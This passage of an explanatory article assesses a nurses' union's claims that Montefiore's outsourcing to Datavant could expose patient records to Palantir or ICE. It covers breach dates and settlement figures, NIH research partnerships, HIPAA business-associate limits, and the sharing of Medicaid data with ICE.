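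Datavant began notifying people on December 6, almost seven months later. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, generally gives a contractor up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital, which then has up to 60 days to tell its patients. The settlement agreement dates the discovery to May 9, 211 days before the notices. But Datavant's outside lawyer gave the date as August 8, exactly 120 days before the notices, in a filing listed in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*. The company may not have worked out whose information was in the account until August.

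The documents also differ on how many people were affected. The Maine filing gives 10,639, the settlement covers 58,309, and Datavant's report to the federal health department gives 320,702. The Maine figure looks like an early count. The settlement may cover only the people Datavant notified itself, with hospitals notifying the rest, but none of the documents explains the difference.

The settlement agreement confirms that Datavant agreed to pay $900,000, not the $900 million that the Bronx Times reported. That is about $15 for each person covered, before lawyers' fees. The larger sum would have exceeded the combined revenue that Datavant and Ciox reported when they merged. People with documented losses could claim up to $5,000, and others could claim a share of what was left. The Arizona court approved the settlement after a hearing on September 22, 2026, according to the official settlement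 website, *Jackson v. Ciox Health, LLC d/b/a Datavant Group*. Datavant denies any wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether its security had been good enough.

NYSNA's use of the plural "breaches" is fair because Ciox had also reported an intrusion into one employee's email account in the summer of 2021, shortly before the merger.

There is no public evidence that the 2024 breach exposed Montefiore patients' information. The breach involved an email account, not the system that delivers records to insurers, but a secure delivery system does not protect information that employees keep in their inboxes. If Montefiore has outsourced the nurses' work to Datavant's staff, how those employees handle patient information matters as much as the software.

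### The two partnerships with Palantir

NYSNA did not name the two partnerships in its press release. The Bronx Times could not confirm a direct connection between the companies, and Montefiore told the paper that the program it was introducing was not connected to Palantir. Two projects of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, fit the union's description.

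| Project | Data | What Datavant does | What Palantir does |
|---|---|---|---|
| National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) | Medical records of more than 13 million people, as of May 2022 | Supplies software that links records without using names | Supplies Foundry, the platform that holds the data |
| A data-linking center for All of Us, a study that aims to enroll a million volunteers | Insurance claims, deaths and environmental conditions | Links the data and checks the risk of exposing someone's identity | Supplies the software that connects the sources |

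Datavant's *The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2022) describes the COVID-19 project. Datavant (2023) announced that NIH had awarded $30 million for the second project to the University of Colorado's medical campus and its partners, including both companies. Palantir called its software the center's "digital backbone" and said the partners would also explore adding electronic health records for volunteers who had agreed to share them. NIH's *Partners* lists the two companies among 11 organizations working under a lead university. The companies therefore work on the same project, but they don't necessarily have a contract with each other.

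Datavant's part in the COVID-19 project is meant to keep names out of the database. Its software turns details such as a patient's name and date of birth into a coded token, and the same details always produce the same token. A separate organization, the Regenstrief Institute, holds the tokens and compares them. *Data Governance Considerations for N3C Linkage* (2021) describes how the institute assigns a shared number to records from two sources when their tokens match. Researchers can then see that the records belong to one person without learning who that person is.

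The union may have had a commercial product in mind rather than public research. The data company OneMedNet sells access to patient data through a product built on Palantir's Foundry, and about 47 million of the patients have Datavant tokens, according to BriefGlance's *OneMedNet Integrates Palantir Foundry, Bolsters Real-World Data Network*. Like the research, this product involves coded data.

Some Montefiore patients could be in these databases already. Montefiore and its medical college run a research institute in the federal program whose members contributed much of the COVID-19 data. If it contributed records, it did so under a research agreement unrelated to utilization review. NIH's list of New York partners that enroll volunteers in All of Us includes Mount Sinai but not Montefiore.

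Datavant's partnership with Palantir does not show that Montefiore's records move between them. Datavant works with most of the country's large health systems, and a company can work with two organizations without sharing one's records with the other, as accounting firms do. For Montefiore's utilization review records to reach Palantir through Datavant, Datavant would have to keep copies and then pass them on or store them on a Palantir system. It would also have to get Montefiore's permission or break its contract. Nobody has produced evidence that any of this happened. The research projects also grew out of the original Datavant's anonymized data business, while the business of releasing medical records came from Ciox.

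If Montefiore's executives don't know which technology Datavant uses, as Hughes reported, they may not know whether any of it runs on Palantir's software. Montefiore's denial could still be sound if the contract lists Datavant's subcontractors and Palantir is not among them.

Palantir also sells hospitals software for dealing with insurers, so the nurses' suspicion was plausible. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee, which both campaign against the company, reports that MaineHealth uses Palantir's software to automate communications with insurers and that Mount Sinai uses its Foundry software. New York City's public hospitals hired Palantir to scan patients' notes and improve Medicaid billing, but dropped the contract in March 2026 after protests. The factsheet does not list Montefiore as a customer, though its list is not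 exhaustive.

### What HIPAA lets a contractor do

HIPAA allows a hospital to send records to a payer to get paid, without asking the patient. The hospital can also hire a company to do this if the two sign a "business associate" agreement that limits what the company may do with the records. The company must protect the records, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same limits. In general, it can use or share the records only in ways the hospital could.

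| What Datavant might do | Does HIPAA allow it without the patient's permission? |
|---|---|
| Send records to a payer for Montefiore | Yes |
| Give a subcontractor access | Yes, if the subcontractor accepts the same limits |
| Remove identifying details and use the rest for its own business | Only if Montefiore's agreement allows it |
| Sell records that identify patients | No, with narrow exceptions |
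| Give records to ICE | Only if the agreement allows it and the request meets HIPAA's conditions, or if another law requires it |

The third row is the easiest for patients to overlook. A company can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of details, including names, street addresses and most dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies to the data, so the company can generally sell it. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee report that the city hospitals' contract let Palantir de-identify patients' information and use it for purposes other than research. They also warn that someone may be able to work out whose records they are, which gets easier as data from more sources is linked.

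Datavant has an interest in such a clause, since it describes itself as the world's largest connector of "identified and de-identified health data". It is not publicly known whether its agreement with Montefiore contains one. If it does, coded information about Bronx patients could end up in commercial databases, possibly including some that run on Palantir's software. That would be a reasonable objection to the deal, but it is different from giving ICE a list of patients. Immigration status is not one of the 18 details, so it could in theory remain in de-identified records, but ICE would still need a name or an address to find anyone.

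HIPAA mostly permits hospitals to disclose records to law enforcement rather than requiring them to. A hospital may comply with a court order or a warrant signed by a judge, which is itself binding. It may also answer an agency's own written demand, such as an administrative subpoena, if the information is relevant, the demand is narrow and de-identified data would not be enough. ICE can issue such subpoenas without a judge, but it has to ask a court to enforce them if the hospital refuses. Montefiore could require Datavant, in their agreement, to forward every such demand to the hospital's lawyers and release nothing on its own. Otherwise, someone at Datavant, which handles tens of millions of requests a year, might decide whether ICE's demand meets HIPAA's conditions.

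### Immigration status in a patient's chart

NYSNA warned that the records "could include immigration status". Some could, but most records probably don't. Doctors rarely need to know a patient's immigration status to treat them, and New York, unlike Florida, does not require hospitals to ask.

A patient's immigration status is more likely to come up when the patient is about to leave the hospital. A social worker may write that a patient can't get coverage for a nursing facility because of their status, which would interest a utilization reviewer because it explains a delayed discharge. A doctor may record that a patient stopped taking medicine after a relative's deportation. Other entries can be indirect signs, such as a foreign passport used as identification or a missing Social Security number. In New York, Medicaid covers emergency care for people whose immigration status keeps them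 from getting full coverage, so the type of coverage can also be a clue.

For enforcement, however, an address may be more useful than a note about status. Almost every hospital record has one.

### What patients were exposed to before

Montefiore was already sending patient records to insurers before it began using the Datavant tool, and the insurers kept them. Some of those records may have passed through Datavant's network even then, because Datavant also serves insurers.

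Montefiore also had a breach in 2013, when an employee stole 12,517 patients' information and sold it to identity thieves. In February 2024 the hospital agreed to pay the federal health department $4.75 million over the case. That is more than five times Datavant's settlement, but the two amounts are a poor guide to which organization is more careful, because one went to a regulator and the other to a group of patients.

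The best-documented route from patient information to Palantir also bypasses Datavant. Hospitals bill Medicaid, the states report Medicaid data to CMS, and CMS has shared some of it with ICE. In December 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, allowed CMS to give ICE the addresses, birth dates and immigration status of people without lawful status in the states that had sued, which include New York. In January CMS sent ICE far more, including data on millions of people, some in the country legally. ICE then shared this data with Palantir, according to court filings covered in New Hampshire Public Radio's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir operates an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people who may be subject to deportation.

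Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, but CMS later sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, and a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instructions, and that its customers "control their own data". The judge has since ordered the states and the Trump administration to agree on the scope of his limits, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. The filings about Palantir, which became public about two weeks after the nurses' town hall, make the fear behind the union's claim about Datavant much more credible, but they do not support the claim itself. A Montefiore patient on Medicaid would face this risk even if the hospital had kept all 12 nurses and never hired Datavant.

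Compared with all this, Datavant probably adds a modest risk. One more company has access to the records, and its employees may be opening charts that only Montefiore's staff used to open. A digital connection with a log could be safer than faxes and email attachments. But a company that serves so many hospitals is an attractive target, and a successful attack on its main systems could do much more damage than an attack on one inbox. In 2024 hackers broke into Change Healthcare, which processes claims for much of the country, and exposed information on about 190 million people.

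The nurses' departure could also affect how much of a patient's record the hospital sends to payers. HIPAA generally requires it to send only the minimum needed. In the invented heart failure case, a nurse would pick three entries that explain the smaller dose of diuretic. A clerk unsure which notes mattered might send all of them, including a social worker's note about the patient's immigration status. A fixed rule for choosing entries could protect privacy better or worse than the nurse, depending on whether it left out social workers' notes.
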